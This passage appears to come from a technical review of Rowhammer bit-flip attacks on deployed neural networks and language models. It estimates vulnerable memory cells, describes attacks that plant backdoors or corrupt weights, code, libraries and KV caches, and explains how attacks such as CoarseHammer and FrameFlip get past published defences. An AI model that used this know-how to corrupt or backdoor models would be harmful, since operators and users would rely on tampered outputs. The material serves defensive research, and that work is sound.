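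The attacker must also get the victim's data into rows next to rows the attacker can open. Operating systems and GPU drivers decide where data goes, but an attacker can often predict their decisions well enough to influence them. In the GPUThor attack with ECC on, Lin and colleagues assumed that nobody else was using the card, which makes its memory allocation easier to predict. The attack could be less reliable on a busy shared card.

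Finally, the attacker has to find out which cells can flip on that machine. Fei notes that even identical chips from one manufacturer differ vastly in where they flip, and that the pattern is distinctive enough to identify the chip. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the A5000 had about five times as many flips per gigabyte as the A4000 or A4500. Because the attacker has to map the vulnerable cells again for each machine, a Rowhammer attack is harder to repeat across thousands of machines than an ordinary software exploit.

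### How many flippable cells lie under a program

The number of flippable cells under a program depends on the program's size and on the memory. In the DDR4 memory that Chen and colleagues used for their attack on compiled models, 17,366 cells in 256 megabytes could flip. As 256 megabytes is about 2,147 million bits, that is

17,366/2,147 ≈ 8 flippable cells per million bits

The code of their ResNet-50 has 311,808 bits, so random placement would put about 2.5 flippable cells under it. A ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million weights, which take up 188 million bits at 8 bits each, so about 1,500 flippable cells would lie under them. The next table repeats the calculation for other memory. The GPU figures come from the flips per gigabyte in Lin and colleagues' paper, and the last row is a hypothetical chip with very few flippable cells.

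| Memory and attack | Flippable cells per million bits | Under 311,808 bits of code | Under 188 million bits of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000, GPUThor | 44 | 14 | 8,300 |
| RTX A6000, GPUThor | 13 | 4 | 2,500 |
| DDR4 scanned by Chen and colleagues | 8 | 2.5 | 1,500 |
| RTX A6000, GPUHammer | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.4 |
| Very resistant memory | 0.01 | 0.003 | 2 |

The counts in the two A6000 rows differ by a factor of about 7,000. A count of flippable cells depends on the best attack known at the time as well as on the chip, so a low count may rise as attacks improve.

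Most of these cells are useless to an attacker. The 2.5 cells storing code give only the 3% chance of a usable critical bit mentioned earlier. Of the 1,500 cells storing weights, about 190 would hold a weight's top bit, and about 95 of those could flip the value they hold. Ninety-five random flips do little harm to such a model, but an attacker who can choose among 95 top bits may well find a damaging combination, since earlier attacks on ResNet-50 needed 11 chosen flips or fewer.

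### When the attacker chooses the placement

These figures assume that the data stays where the system first puts it. An attacker who can influence placement can look for a flippable cell, then try to get a critical bit into it. The attack then depends on whether a suitable cell exists anywhere in the memory the attacker can use.

Operating systems usually place data in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. A bit can move to a different page of physical memory, but it keeps its position within the page. In Chen and colleagues' memory, 17,366 flippable cells are spread over 32,768 possible positions, which gives an average of 0.53 cells for each position. About half of them flip in the right direction, or 0.265 on average. The chance that at least one cell suits a given bit is therefore

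1 − *e*<sup>−0.265</sup> ≈ 23%

With random placement, the chance for the same bit is about 0.0004%. The table extends the calculation to the 29 bits that defeat sudo's password check and the 8,091 critical bits in the ResNet-50 code. The last column assumes one gigabyte of the very resistant memory, with 0.01 flippable cells per million bits.

| Bits that would serve the attacker | Random placement | Chosen placement | Chosen placement, very resistant memory |
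|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 29 (sudo) | 0.01% | Over 99.9% | 4% |
| 8,091 (ResNet-50 code) | 3% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

These are upper limits, because no attacker can move every page to every location. They still explain why Rowhammer attacks on small targets succeed. The model's code is nearly 300 times as likely as sudo to have a usable critical bit when placement is random, but the difference almost disappears when the attacker chooses the placement in the DDR4 memory.

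In very resistant memory, the attacker again benefits from a model having more critical bits than a small conventional target. CoarseHammer succeeded in simulations of memory this resistant because it can use a flip at any of many bits. As memory improves, it therefore protects a small conventional target before it protects a model, provided the attacker can control placement in both cases.

### Models and other software on the same card

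Rowhammer disturbs a memory row the same way whether the row holds weights, a page table or a password check. Hardware protections also treat all data alike, so differences in vulnerability must come from how much memory each target uses, where it is stored and how many of its bits would be useful for an attacker to flip.

The attacks on the A6000 allow a rough comparison between page tables and model weights. In a GPU page-table entry, 25 of 64 bits, or 39%, can help an attacker gain control. If half the weights in a 16-bit floating-point model have a critical top exponent bit, as in the classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, about 3% of the model's bits are critical. Page tables therefore have a larger share of bits useful to an attacker, but a language model with 8 billion such weights fills about 15 GiB of the card's memory, and page tables are much smaller unless an attacker creates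 more of them.

Even at GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, about 240 of the memory cells holding that model could flip. Even if the attacker couldn't control where the model was placed, about four of those cells would hold critical bits and flip in the right direction. Finding them would be slow, since Lin and colleagues spent a day on each bank and the model would occupy about 120 banks. GPUThor removes this delay for both targets. It finds a flip suitable for attacking page tables on the A6000 in about 20 seconds, compared with 20 hours for GPUHammer's method.

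Models are also more likely than most conventional software to be stored in GPU memory, where some cloud providers leave ECC off. Login servers and databases usually keep their data in main memory, which on servers often has ECC. This difference comes from how people deploy the programs, and an operator can remove much of it by turning on ECC or choosing a different GPU.

Neural networks do differ from other software in that many different changes to the weights can give a model much the same hidden behaviour, so an attacker can choose changes that a particular chip's flippable cells allow. Fei does this by designing a backdoor around a map of those cells. The developers of sudo have already fixed which bits control its password check, so an attacker has to find flippable cells that match those bits.

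## What defences built for neural networks leave exposed

Memory hardware still doesn't stop every bit flip, so researchers have also built defences into neural networks themselves. Most of the defences published before 2025 protect weights. Attackers can bypass these defences by flipping bits in biases, machine code or shared libraries. Two newer defences, BitShield and ObfusBFA, also protect code.

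### Checksums

A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. A model's owner can store checksums of the weights before deployment and have the program recalculate them while the model runs. If a result differs from the stored checksum, the weights have changed.

RADAR (2021) stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. Abumandour and colleagues explain that it protects the top bits of 8-bit weights because gradient-guided attacks nearly always flip those. HASHTAG, also from 2021, uses longer checksums called hashes and checks only the layers that such an attack would target.

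A 2-bit checksum has only four possible values, so some combinations of flips leave the checksum unchanged. Suppose a checksum counts the negative weights in a group and keeps the remainder after division by 4. Flipping one weight's top bit from 0 to 1 makes that weight negative and raises the count by one. If the attacker also flips another weight's top bit from 1 to 0, the count returns to its old value and the check passes.

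RADAR also needs secure on-chip memory for its stored checksums. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) note in *DeepNcode* that an attacker who can reach the checksums can break the defence with one additional fault.

Attackers can also target the code that compares the checksums. Chen and colleagues give an example from a compiled model in which one flip turns a copy instruction into one that helps end the current function early. If the checksum comparison comes later in that function, it never runs. The attacker can then change the weights without setting off an alarm.

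### How much a perfect weight checksum would cover

Suppose a checksum caught every change to the weights and biases, and nobody could tamper with it. In Gongye and Fei's 5.8-kilobyte DPU file, it would cover about 15 of the 9,751 critical bits:

15/9,751 ≈ 0.15%

If the weights and biases grew to 25 megabytes and the same share of their bits were critical, they would hold about 660,000 of the roughly 670,000 critical bits, so the same checksum would cover 98.5% of them.

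We can therefore infer little from the 0.15% figure about large models, in which weights take up nearly all the space. But 98.5% may be far too high, because a much smaller share of the bits in the added weights may be critical. If none of them were, coverage would stay at 0.15%.

Neither percentage is the attacker's chance of failure, because the attacker needs only one critical bit and both versions of the file have 9,736 outside the checksum's reach. In memory with 37.4 flippable cells per million bits, half of them usable, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of these bits lies over a usable cell. Against an attacker who cannot influence where the data goes, the checksum would reduce the enlarged model's exposure from almost 100% to 17%, but it would make almost no difference for the small file.

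About 3,700 of the uncovered bits are in instructions, so flipping them can do harm even after the program has started.

### Decoys, random exits and longer codes

Other defences are meant to mislead attackers or make them flip more bits. NeuroPots (2023) plants decoys called honey weights, which look like the most damaging targets to an attacker who ranks weights by gradient. The program then needs to check only the decoys. If one changes, the program restores the weights from a clean copy in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot alter.

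Aegis (2023) adds small classifiers, called exits, at several points in the network and randomly picks one to produce each answer. A flip affects only the exits that come after it. If a network has nine exits and uses each equally often, a flip just before the last exit affects one answer in nine, while a flip between the first and second affects eight in nine.

DeepNcode stores each weight in a longer pattern of bits, chosen so that valid patterns differ in many positions. In ordinary 4-bit storage, one flip turns 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). In an example from Velčický and colleagues, the same change takes seven flips with DeepNcode. Because the protection comes from the encoding, it works however the attacker chooses the weights, but it relies on the routine that decodes them. Velčický and colleagues assume that this routine is in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. That is reasonable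 for many small devices, but servers usually run programs from DRAM.

Binarization goes further than ordinary quantization by storing weights as single bits, so no flip can change a weight very much. Other defences move the weights around. HammerDodger, which Gongye, Fei and two colleagues published in 2023, shuffles the order of a layer's channels (its separate output signals) so that an attacker's list of positions goes out of date. According to Yan and colleagues, it increases running time by 0.8%.

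The next table gives reported results for several of these defences, as later papers by Velčický, Chen, Abumandour, Yan and their colleagues quote them.

| Defence | Reported protection | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Detection rate of 96.1% on ResNet-18 | Less than 1% more computation |
| HASHTAG | Detection rate of 100% on ResNet-18 | 0.01% more computation |
| NeuroPots | Stops 93.3% or 100% of attacks, depending on the paper | 3.9% or 9.7% more time; about 1 point of accuracy |
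| Aegis | Attack success 5 to 10 times lower | About 1.2 points of accuracy; over 3 times the memory for small networks |
| DeepNcode | 11.3 to 12.4 times as many flips needed on 8-bit models | 50% to 125% more memory |
| Binarized weights | 541 flips needed on ResNet-20 instead of 28 | Retraining; 2.3 to 4.1 points of accuracy |

DeepNcode's improvement is unlikely to be chance, because it is well above the roughly fourfold variation in flip counts that Hector and colleagues found between training runs of one model. But a higher flip count for one attack does not guarantee protection from another. In Yan and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-32, an attack that plants a backdoor still succeeded 94.8% of the time against binarized weights, and an attack that makes the model mislabel one chosen image always succeeded.

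### Attacks on the biases

CoarseHammer avoids most of these defences because it attacks high-precision tensors rather than the 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues tested it against two of the defences.

One was Ranger, which records the largest value that each activation layer produces on a sample of training images and later cuts off anything above it. Ranger did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six quantized classifiers. In 91% of their activation layers, Ranger's limits were the same as the ends of the 8-bit range, where the model already clips its outputs, so Ranger lets through the extreme outputs that a flipped bias produces. Ranger should help in a floating-point model, where flips can produce enormous values.

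Stricter limits, set separately for every channel of every operation, helped on one model. They cut CoarseHammer's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on five classifiers.

The other defence, Aegis, was tested on ResNet-18. Every CoarseHammer run still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and the median number of flips needed rose only from 4 to 6. Against the older attack by Rakin and colleagues, Aegis had raised the number of flips needed by a factor of up to 38.4. Most of CoarseHammer's targets are so early in the network that their errors reach at least eight of its nine exits. When Abumandour and colleagues trained Aegis's extra classifiers on CoarseHammer's own flips, the median rose to 10, but 99% of runs still succeeded.

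They also argue, without testing it, that CoarseHammer would get past RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots because it does not target the top bits of 8-bit weights, choose layers by gradient or get diverted by decoys. The argument is convincing for the versions of the defences they describe, but an owner could extend a checksum to every bias and normalization weight. These tensors are small, so checking them should add little overhead. The gap comes from what the designers chose to protect, so a better choice could close it for parameters.

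### Attacks on the code

None of the defences above checks the code that runs the model. FrameFlip, which flips one bit in a shared mathematics library, also defeats a defence that checks the final answer.

That defence, DeepDyve, runs a second, smaller network alongside the main one. If their outputs differ, the main network repeats its calculation. This worked well against flipped weights, because the smaller network has its own weights. But both networks use the same library, so FrameFlip corrupts both. In a test on a traffic-sign classifier, DeepDyve's false-alarm rate rose to 99.42%. Repeating the calculation does not help, because the repeat uses the same damaged code. An operator who saw that many alarms would at least know that something was wrong.

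### BitShield

Chen and colleagues designed BitShield (2025) for models compiled into standalone programs. It checks whether the model computes its answers in a normal way, rather than checking the weights directly.

A classifier's output is a list of probabilities *y*, one for each class. Let *u* be a list in which every class has the same probability, as in a random guess. BitShield measures the difference between the two lists and calculates its gradient with respect to the weights of the last layer:

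*g* = gradient of *D*(*u*, *y*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The gradient *g* shows how the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the answer into a guess. BitShield adds up the absolute values of the numbers in *g* to get a single score.

Before deployment, the owner calculates this score for every training image and records the lowest, average and highest values. BitShield accepts scores between

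lowest − 0.3 × (average − lowest)

and

highest + 0.3 × (highest − average)

If the three recorded values are 2, 5 and 10, the accepted range is 1.1 to 11.5. An image that scores 14 sets off an alarm. BitShield does not need the correct label or the location of the flipped bit, so it can detect attacks on both weights and code.

BitShield protects its own code by using a checksum of the program's code as a key. The compiler scrambles some of the numbers that the test needs by combining them with the correct checksum, and the running program unscrambles them with a newly calculated one. For example, the scrambling could use XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Combining 1011 with the key 0110 then produces 1101, and repeating the operation with the same key restores 1011. If a flip has changed the code and the key comes out as 0111, the result is 1010. The test then works with wrong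 numbers and will probably raise an alarm. Skipping the test also produces an abnormal result.

BitShield also compares the code's checksum with a stored value before every layer and crashes the program if they differ. An attacker might disable this comparison with one flip, but would still have to get past the other test.

### How BitShield did against informed attackers

Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten floating-point image classifiers. They simulated memory with between 0.16 and 64.54 flippable cells per million bits, based on a survey of 40 DDR4 modules. The attackers knew the model, the defence and the position of every flippable cell. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without causing a crash or an alarm.

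| Target of the attack | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
|---|---|---|
| Code, using the most damaging flips | 100% | 0% |
| Code, using less noticeable flips | 100% | 0% |
| Weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |

BitShield increased running time by 2.47% on average, and by 8.22% for the one model with 1,000 classes, because that model's last layer is larger. It raised no false alarms on the ordinary test images of two models, but it flagged 1.32% of images from other datasets on one model and 0.01% on the other.

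None of the 5,000 attacks on code succeeded, but this result is less conclusive than it looks because 2,346 of them never began. In those cases, the attacker found no usable bit that would escape BitShield. BitShield's two checks stopped another 2,511 attacks, and the remaining 143 did too little damage. In memory with more flippable cells, more attacks would reach the checks.

Attacks on weights succeeded 24.8% of the time on a GoogLeNet trained on CIFAR-10, but 1.6% of the time on the same network trained on handwritten digits. The attackers avoided flipping the weights that most affected BitShield's score. When they could avoid up to 90% of them, their average success rate rose to 15.3%. The successful attacks did less damage than before, leaving the models about 54% accurate on average.

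BitShield prevents wrong answers partly by causing crashes. A flip almost anywhere in the protected code changes its checksum and stops the program. The definition of a critical bit used for the DPU file includes bits that cause crashes, so under that definition nearly every bit of the protected code is critical. This tradeoff makes sense if a wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer, but it gives an attacker who only wants to shut the model down more bits to choose from.

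BitShield also covers only some deployed models. Abumandour and colleagues point out that it does not protect models that run in PyTorch, TensorFlow or llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. Chen and colleagues did not test language models or quantized models. In 2025 Yan and colleagues wrote that BitShield cannot protect quantized models because it needs gradients. But their own defence calculates gradients for such models by temporarily converting the weights back to real numbers, so this obstacle may be removable.

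### ObfusBFA

ObfusBFA (Yan et al., 2026) moves critical bits so that an attacker no longer knows where they are. It covers weights, compiled models and shared libraries.

ObfusBFA adds dummy neurons and layers that do not change the model's answer. Suppose two neurons output 2 and 5, and the next layer multiplies these by 3 and 1 and adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. A dummy neuron that outputs 0, with a weight of 0 in the next layer, leaves the sum at 11 but takes up space, so the weights stored after it move to new positions. ObfusBFA also inserts random numbers of instructions that do nothing into the code.

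The defence first searches for critical bits, then adds enough dummies that none of their old positions is still critical. The owner can repeat the process with new random choices. Rebuilding the affected part of a library takes less than a second.

Yan and colleagues tested it against attacks on all three targets:

| Target | Model | Before the attack | After, undefended | After, with ObfusBFA |
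|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 10 flips | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.1% | 75.9% |
| Weights, 156 flips | ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| Compiled code, average over 72 critical bits | ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 21.3% | 85.0% |
| OpenBLAS library, average over 85 critical bits | ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 31.2% | 91.7% |

The defence also worked when the program contained its own copy of OpenBLAS and when it used FBGEMM, another mathematics library. On three language models, the defence cut one attack's success rate from at least 97.1% to zero.

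The overhead was modest in most tests. Protecting ResNet-20's weights added 6.6% to its running time. The modified libraries changed running time by between −13.2% and +5.0%, and Yan and colleagues suggest that better code alignment explains some of the speedups. Compiled model files grew by up to 10.7%.

ObfusBFA stopped all the code attacks on ResNet-50 in Yan and colleagues' tests, and BitShield did the same in Chen and colleagues' tests. Yan and colleagues give BitShield's rate as 97.9%, but that figure matches an average from Chen and colleagues' tests that includes attacks on weights. The difference is therefore not evidence that ObfusBFA protects code better.

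### Where ObfusBFA could fail

In Yan and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows how ObfusBFA works but not the random choices it made. The attacker flips extra bits around each known position to try to hit the one that moved. In code, these extra flips caused more crashes and timeouts but no loss of accuracy. In weights, they lowered ResNet-20's accuracy from 85.4% to 76.1% in the worst case, and one attack that forces wrong labels still succeeded 22.9% of the time on ResNet-34.

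An attacker who learned the new layout could attack again. Yan and colleagues suggest changing it every ten minutes or so, because a Rowhammer attack can take hours. But most of that time can go into preparation. Once Abumandour and colleagues had mapped the flippable cells, CoarseHammer took 24 to 32 seconds on a real server. An attacker who could discover a layout quickly would therefore have time to attack before it changed.

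ObfusBFA also relies on misdirected flips being harmless. Yan and colleagues support this assumption with a test of OpenBLAS, in which reversing a jump rarely lowered accuracy. Misdirected flips are more likely to do harm in compiled models, where Chen and colleagues found that an average of 2.88% of bits were critical. At that rate, 20 random flips would have a 44% chance of hitting at least one critical bit, although other flips might crash the program first.

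Floating-point weights could be a bigger problem. Adding dummy weights moves the real ones by a whole number of weights, so a flip meant for the top exponent bit of one weight will land on the same bit of another, unless it hits a dummy. In the classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, nearly half of the weights had a critical bit in that position. Moving the weights may stop an attacker from planting a particular backdoor, but the misdirected flip could still ruin the model. To test the defence against general damage to weights, Yan and colleagues used the attack by Rakin and colleagues, which was designed for quantized models.

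High-precision tensors raise the same concern. Abumandour and colleagues argue that ObfusBFA would not stop CoarseHammer, which can use a flip anywhere in these tensors. They did not test this, and the result is hard to predict because, on a real server, CoarseHammer has to work out where the tensors will be from their shapes, which ObfusBFA's dummy neurons change at random.

ObfusBFA does not treat a bit as critical if flipping it only causes a crash. Like BitShield, it does more to prevent wrong answers than to keep the model running.

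### Coverage of each defence

Gongye and Fei were right that the defences available in 2024 missed much of a deployed model. The two newer defences cover more of it, but neither has been shown to protect the high-precision tensors of a quantized model. Their tests also leave out the CPU code that directs a GPU and the KV cache that a language model's users share. Chen and colleagues exclude intermediate results because each inference overwrites them, but a shared KV cache can persist across many requests.

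In the table, "no" means that the defence does not check or protect that part, or that an attack on it got through.

| Defence | Weights | High-precision tensors | Compiled code | Shared libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Top bits of 8-bit weights | No | No | No |
| HASHTAG | Layers that gradients mark as vulnerable | At most in those layers | No | No |
| NeuroPots | Against attacks guided by gradients | No | No | No |
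| Aegis | Partly | No | No | No |
| DeepNcode | 4-bit and 8-bit weights | No | No | No |
| Binarized weights | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ranger | Errors outside the normal range | No | No | No |
| DeepDyve | Detects most faults | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| BitShield | Stopped 92.5% of attacks on floating-point models | Not tested in quantized models | Stopped all attacks tested | Not applicable, since compiled models contain their own code |
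| ObfusBFA | Stopped most attacks tested | Not tested separately | Prevented accuracy loss in all tests | Prevented accuracy loss in all tests |

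## What a complete protection scheme covers, and at what cost

Even the broadest defences built for neural networks leave parts of a running model exposed. Gongye and Fei ask for "systematic and comprehensive" protection but don't define either term. Here, a scheme is systematic if it covers every part of the running model whenever a bit flip in that part can do harm, and performs every task that protection involves.

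A complete protection scheme covers a model while it is stored as a file, while a program loads it, while the loaded copy is in memory, and while the processor computes with it. The scheme must prevent bit flips, detect them, correct them and recover from them. Correcting a flip means restoring the right value while the model keeps running. Recovering means returning the model to a known good state, for example by reloading it.

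| Part | Failure that researchers have shown | Moments to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Galil and colleagues cut an 8-bit ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.4% with one flip | All |
| Scaling factors and other high-precision tensors | Gongye and Fei reduced ResNet-18 to guessing with one flip in a scaling factor | All |
| Model code | Chen and colleagues found that 2.88% of code bits were critical on average | All |
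| Shared libraries | Li and colleagues reduced ten classifiers to guessing or worse through one library | All |
| Headers and names | Gongye and Fei froze the accelerator board by changing region names | Storage and loading |
| Working data | Yamamoto and Matsuura changed up to 100% of later answers with one flip in a shared cache | Memory and computation |
| Page tables and drivers | *GPUBreach* describes taking over the host through flips in GPU page tables | Memory |
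| The checker itself | Chen and colleagues showed how one flip can skip a checksum comparison | All |

The duties matter to different degrees in each row. If the loader detects a damaged name and fetches another copy of the file, the name doesn't have to be corrected in place, but a damaged scaling factor spoils every answer until it is repaired. Prevention depends mostly on the memory hardware and the operator, who can switch on ECC and avoid sharing a card with strangers. The other duties need the methods described below.

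### Signed model files

A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest, often 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the data changes about half the bits of the digest. A model's publisher calculates the digest of the model file and signs it with a private key. The program that loads the model recalculates the digest, checks it against the signature using the publisher's public key, and rejects the file if the check fails.

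Ordinary hash functions work through a file from beginning to end, which is slow for large models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes. A Merkle tree is faster because it splits the file into blocks that many processors can hash at once. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, repeating until only one, the root, remains. With this method, Gan and Ghodsi hashed models on a GPU up to 269 times as fast as on a CPU.

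A signature check would have caught every flip in Gongye and Fei's experiment, because they changed the file before loading it. But it doesn't catch flips that happen after the check. For example, if the CPU checks the file and then copies it to the GPU, a bit can flip in between. Gan and Ghodsi catch such flips by hashing the copy already in GPU memory, but they assume that nobody tampers with the model after that.

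### Hashing memory while the model runs

The simplest way to cover a loaded model is to rehash it at intervals. This works for weights and code because they should not change between updates. Santriaji, Algary and colleagues, in *Work in Progress*, hashed each layer of a network separately and report that this detected all flips. But they could not tell from a layer's digest which parameter was wrong, so they had to restore the whole layer. Hashing smaller blocks means restoring less data after a flip but storing more digests. With 32-byte digests and the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi used, the digests take up about 0.4% as much memory as the model.

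Yamamoto and Matsuura applied the idea to the shared KV cache. Their modified version of vLLM hashes each shared block when it is complete and again before each new request uses it. If the digests differ, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The change took about 100 lines of code and caught all 120 injected flips. Without the check, a flip in the top exponent bit changed at least 91% of the next 100 answers, and even a flip in the lowest mantissa bit changed about a third of them.

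The check did not measurably slow the model, but the test handled one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy the block (2.25 MiB for the model tested) from the GPU to the CPU. The check would also miss any flip that happened after it ran but before the GPU next read the block. vLLM's developers declined the patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. Their decision is defensible for now, since nobody has yet used Rowhammer to flip a bit in a chosen shared block.

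### Authentication codes

A hash helps only if the attacker cannot change the reference digest to match the altered data. A message authentication code prevents this because computing a valid code requires a secret key. Hardware can store a code with every block of memory and check it on every read, so it detects a flip the next time the block is read.

An attacker who controls the host could still put back an old block with its old code. To prevent this, designers arrange the codes in a hash tree, similar to a Merkle tree, and keep the root inside the processor. Rowhammer alone could hardly reproduce a whole old block, so hash trees matter mainly when the attacker controls the host.

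Authentication codes take up memory, and reading them takes time. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by hiding the codes in the model's own weights. Quantization rounds each weight up or down, and often either choice is acceptable. In a group of 512 four-bit weights, SILK chooses some of the roundings so that the lowest bits pass 36 secret parity tests. Each test adds up a secret selection of these bits, and the key determines whether the total must be odd or even. An attacker who alters the group without knowing the key has about one chance in 69 billion of passing all 36 tests.

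The accelerator may start computing with a group of weights once both that group and the next have passed their tests. It keeps the results on the chip until a longer, 128-bit code confirms the whole segment. SILK checks activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) and the KV cache in a similar way.

Qi and colleagues evaluated SILK as a simulated hardware design. Compared with using no checks, reading all the weights of a small language model took 0.41% longer with SILK and 1.95% longer with a design that stores its codes separately. SILK's checking circuits were 28% larger than that design's. SILK raised the language models' average perplexity by less than 0.4%. An operator cannot add these circuits to an existing GPU.

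*SANAI* (2026) instead embeds an error-correcting code in the weights, so the hardware can repair flips as well as detect them. A secret key determines how the code spreads its check bits, which makes it hard for an attacker to concentrate enough flips in one place to overwhelm the code. The method uses no extra memory, and its checker adds 0.41% to the chip's area. Accuracy stayed close to normal with up to 12% of bits wrong, but the code protects only sensitive weight bits.

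### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption hides data from an attacker but does not necessarily reveal changes to it. A common method, counter mode, generates a secret sequence of bits called a pad and combines it with the data by XOR. If the weight is 3 (00000011) and the pad is 10110101, memory stores 10110110. An attacker who flips the top stored bit leaves 00110110, which decrypts to 10000011, or −125, the same result as flipping the top bit of the unencrypted weight.

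Santriaji and colleagues found that one flip in the encrypted weights of a small digit classifier could cut its accuracy from 98% to 16.5%. Other kinds of encryption turn one flip into many wrong bits after decryption, which gives the attacker less control but can do more damage. In either case, the hardware needs an authentication code to detect the change.

Confidential computing on GPUs offers limited protection against bit flips. It is meant to keep a cloud company's own software away from a customer's data. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 starts only approved firmware and supplies cryptographic proof of its state (attestation). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that data moving between the CPU and GPU is encrypted and authenticated, but the H100's own memory is not protected. The main overheads are these transfers and a delay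 whenever the CPU starts a job on the GPU.

Accounts conflict on whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that Blackwell's B100 adds memory encryption. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both generations control access to the memory but leave the data there unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected throughout, including in GPU memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) argues that NVIDIA's secrecy makes the H100's guarantees hard to evaluate.

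None of these descriptions shows that the GPU checks its memory for altered bits. Access control does not stop Rowhammer, because the attack flips bits in the victim's data without writing to it. Attestation shows what the system started with, not what is in memory later. Until NVIDIA documents such a check, an operator should not count on confidential computing to detect flips in GPU memory.

Full protection would take a lot of computing power without special circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that includes an authentication code, would use about 11% of the chip's computing power.

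### Checksums inside matrix multiplication

Hashes and authentication codes protect stored data but not the arithmetic. But a matrix multiplication can include a checksum of its own. If the inputs *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights *W* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product *Y* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Adding the two rows of *A* gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by *W* gives (62, 72). These numbers should equal the column totals of *Y*, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a bit flip during the calculation turns the 50 into 18, the second column adds up to 40 instead of 72 and the check fails.

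This version misses flips in the stored weights. If a flip changes the 8 in *W* to 0, the rows of *Y* are (19, 6) and (43, 18), and the second column adds up to 24. The check uses the same wrong weight, so it also gives 24. To catch the error, the owner has to add up each row of the correct weights in advance, which gives 11 and 15. Multiplying *A* by these totals gives 41 and 93, but the rows of the faulty *Y* add up to 25 and 61.

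The choice also affects how much computation the check adds. If *A* has *m* rows and *W* has *n* columns, the column check increases the number of multiplications by a fraction of about 1/*m*. That is 0.2% when the model processes 512 word fragments at once, but 100% when it generates a single answer one fragment at a time. The check with stored row totals increases the number by about 1/*n*, or 0.02% for 4,096 columns. Both checks also add up the outputs. Huang and colleagues protect only selected layers because checksums need extra memory accesses, and memory access already limits the speed of language models.

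In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the check must allow a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) examines false alarms and missed errors for multiplication in bfloat16. *ReaLM* also tolerates errors that should not affect the answer, to avoid needless recalculation.

Such tolerances work better against accidental errors than against attacks. Simple totals also use no secret key, so an attacker could choose two flips that leave a row's total unchanged, one raising a weight and the other lowering a neighbouring weight by the same amount.

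### Running the model two or three times

An operator can run two copies of a model and compare their answers. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which copy is at fault. With three copies, the majority answer is probably right, so the service can continue.

The copies must have separate weights and code, because running one damaged copy three times gives the same wrong answer three times. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each copy, and these chances are independent, the chance of corrupting at least two of three is

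3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 2.8%

The three copies are probably not independent if they are all on one card, because an attacker who has found a way to corrupt one can probably use it on the others.

Healthy copies may also produce different results. Yamamoto and Matsuura found that recomputing a cache block could give slightly different bits because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a comparison that tolerates small differences. It uses a compact record of a model's intermediate values, which someone else can check by running the same request again. The method is meant for customers who do not trust the company running a model, but an operator could use it to check a sample of answers on a separate machine.

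If a flip has changed every answer and the operator checks 1% of them, there is about a 5% chance that none of the first 300 is checked. Checking 1% takes about a hundredth as much computing as running a full second copy, but it would almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects one request in a million.

### Testing Gongye and Fei's recommendations against cost

For critical applications, Gongye and Fei recommend triple redundancy, which they call proven but expensive. If that costs too much, they suggest combining several measures. The operator would use ECC memory, and developers would add a second ECC in software to every 4-byte block of the model file, with extra hardware to process it. Developers would also test the driver and the application thoroughly with damaged files. They conclude that there is no universal solution.

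Triple redundancy is practical for small models. Three copies of Gongye and Fei's digit network take 17.4 kilobytes. Three copies of a language model with 8 billion two-byte weights take 48 gigabytes, the entire memory of an RTX A6000, which leaves no room for the KV cache. The operator would need three cards and roughly three times the electricity. Separate hardware is necessary in any case, because some flips in Gongye and Fei's experiment froze the whole board and would have stopped every copy on it.

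The software ECC also adds more overhead as models grow. A standard code corrects one flip per block and detects two, but could still fail if three bits flip. It needs 7 check bits for every 32 bits of data, or 22% more memory, which is 3.5 gigabytes for the 16-gigabyte language model. Reading the extra data would slow a model that spends most of its time reading weights by up to 18%.

Galil and colleagues suggest saving money by protecting only the sign bits that do the most damage when flipped, with either extra copies or an ECC. But this approach relies on one method of ranking bits, and other search methods can find critical bits that it leaves unprotected.

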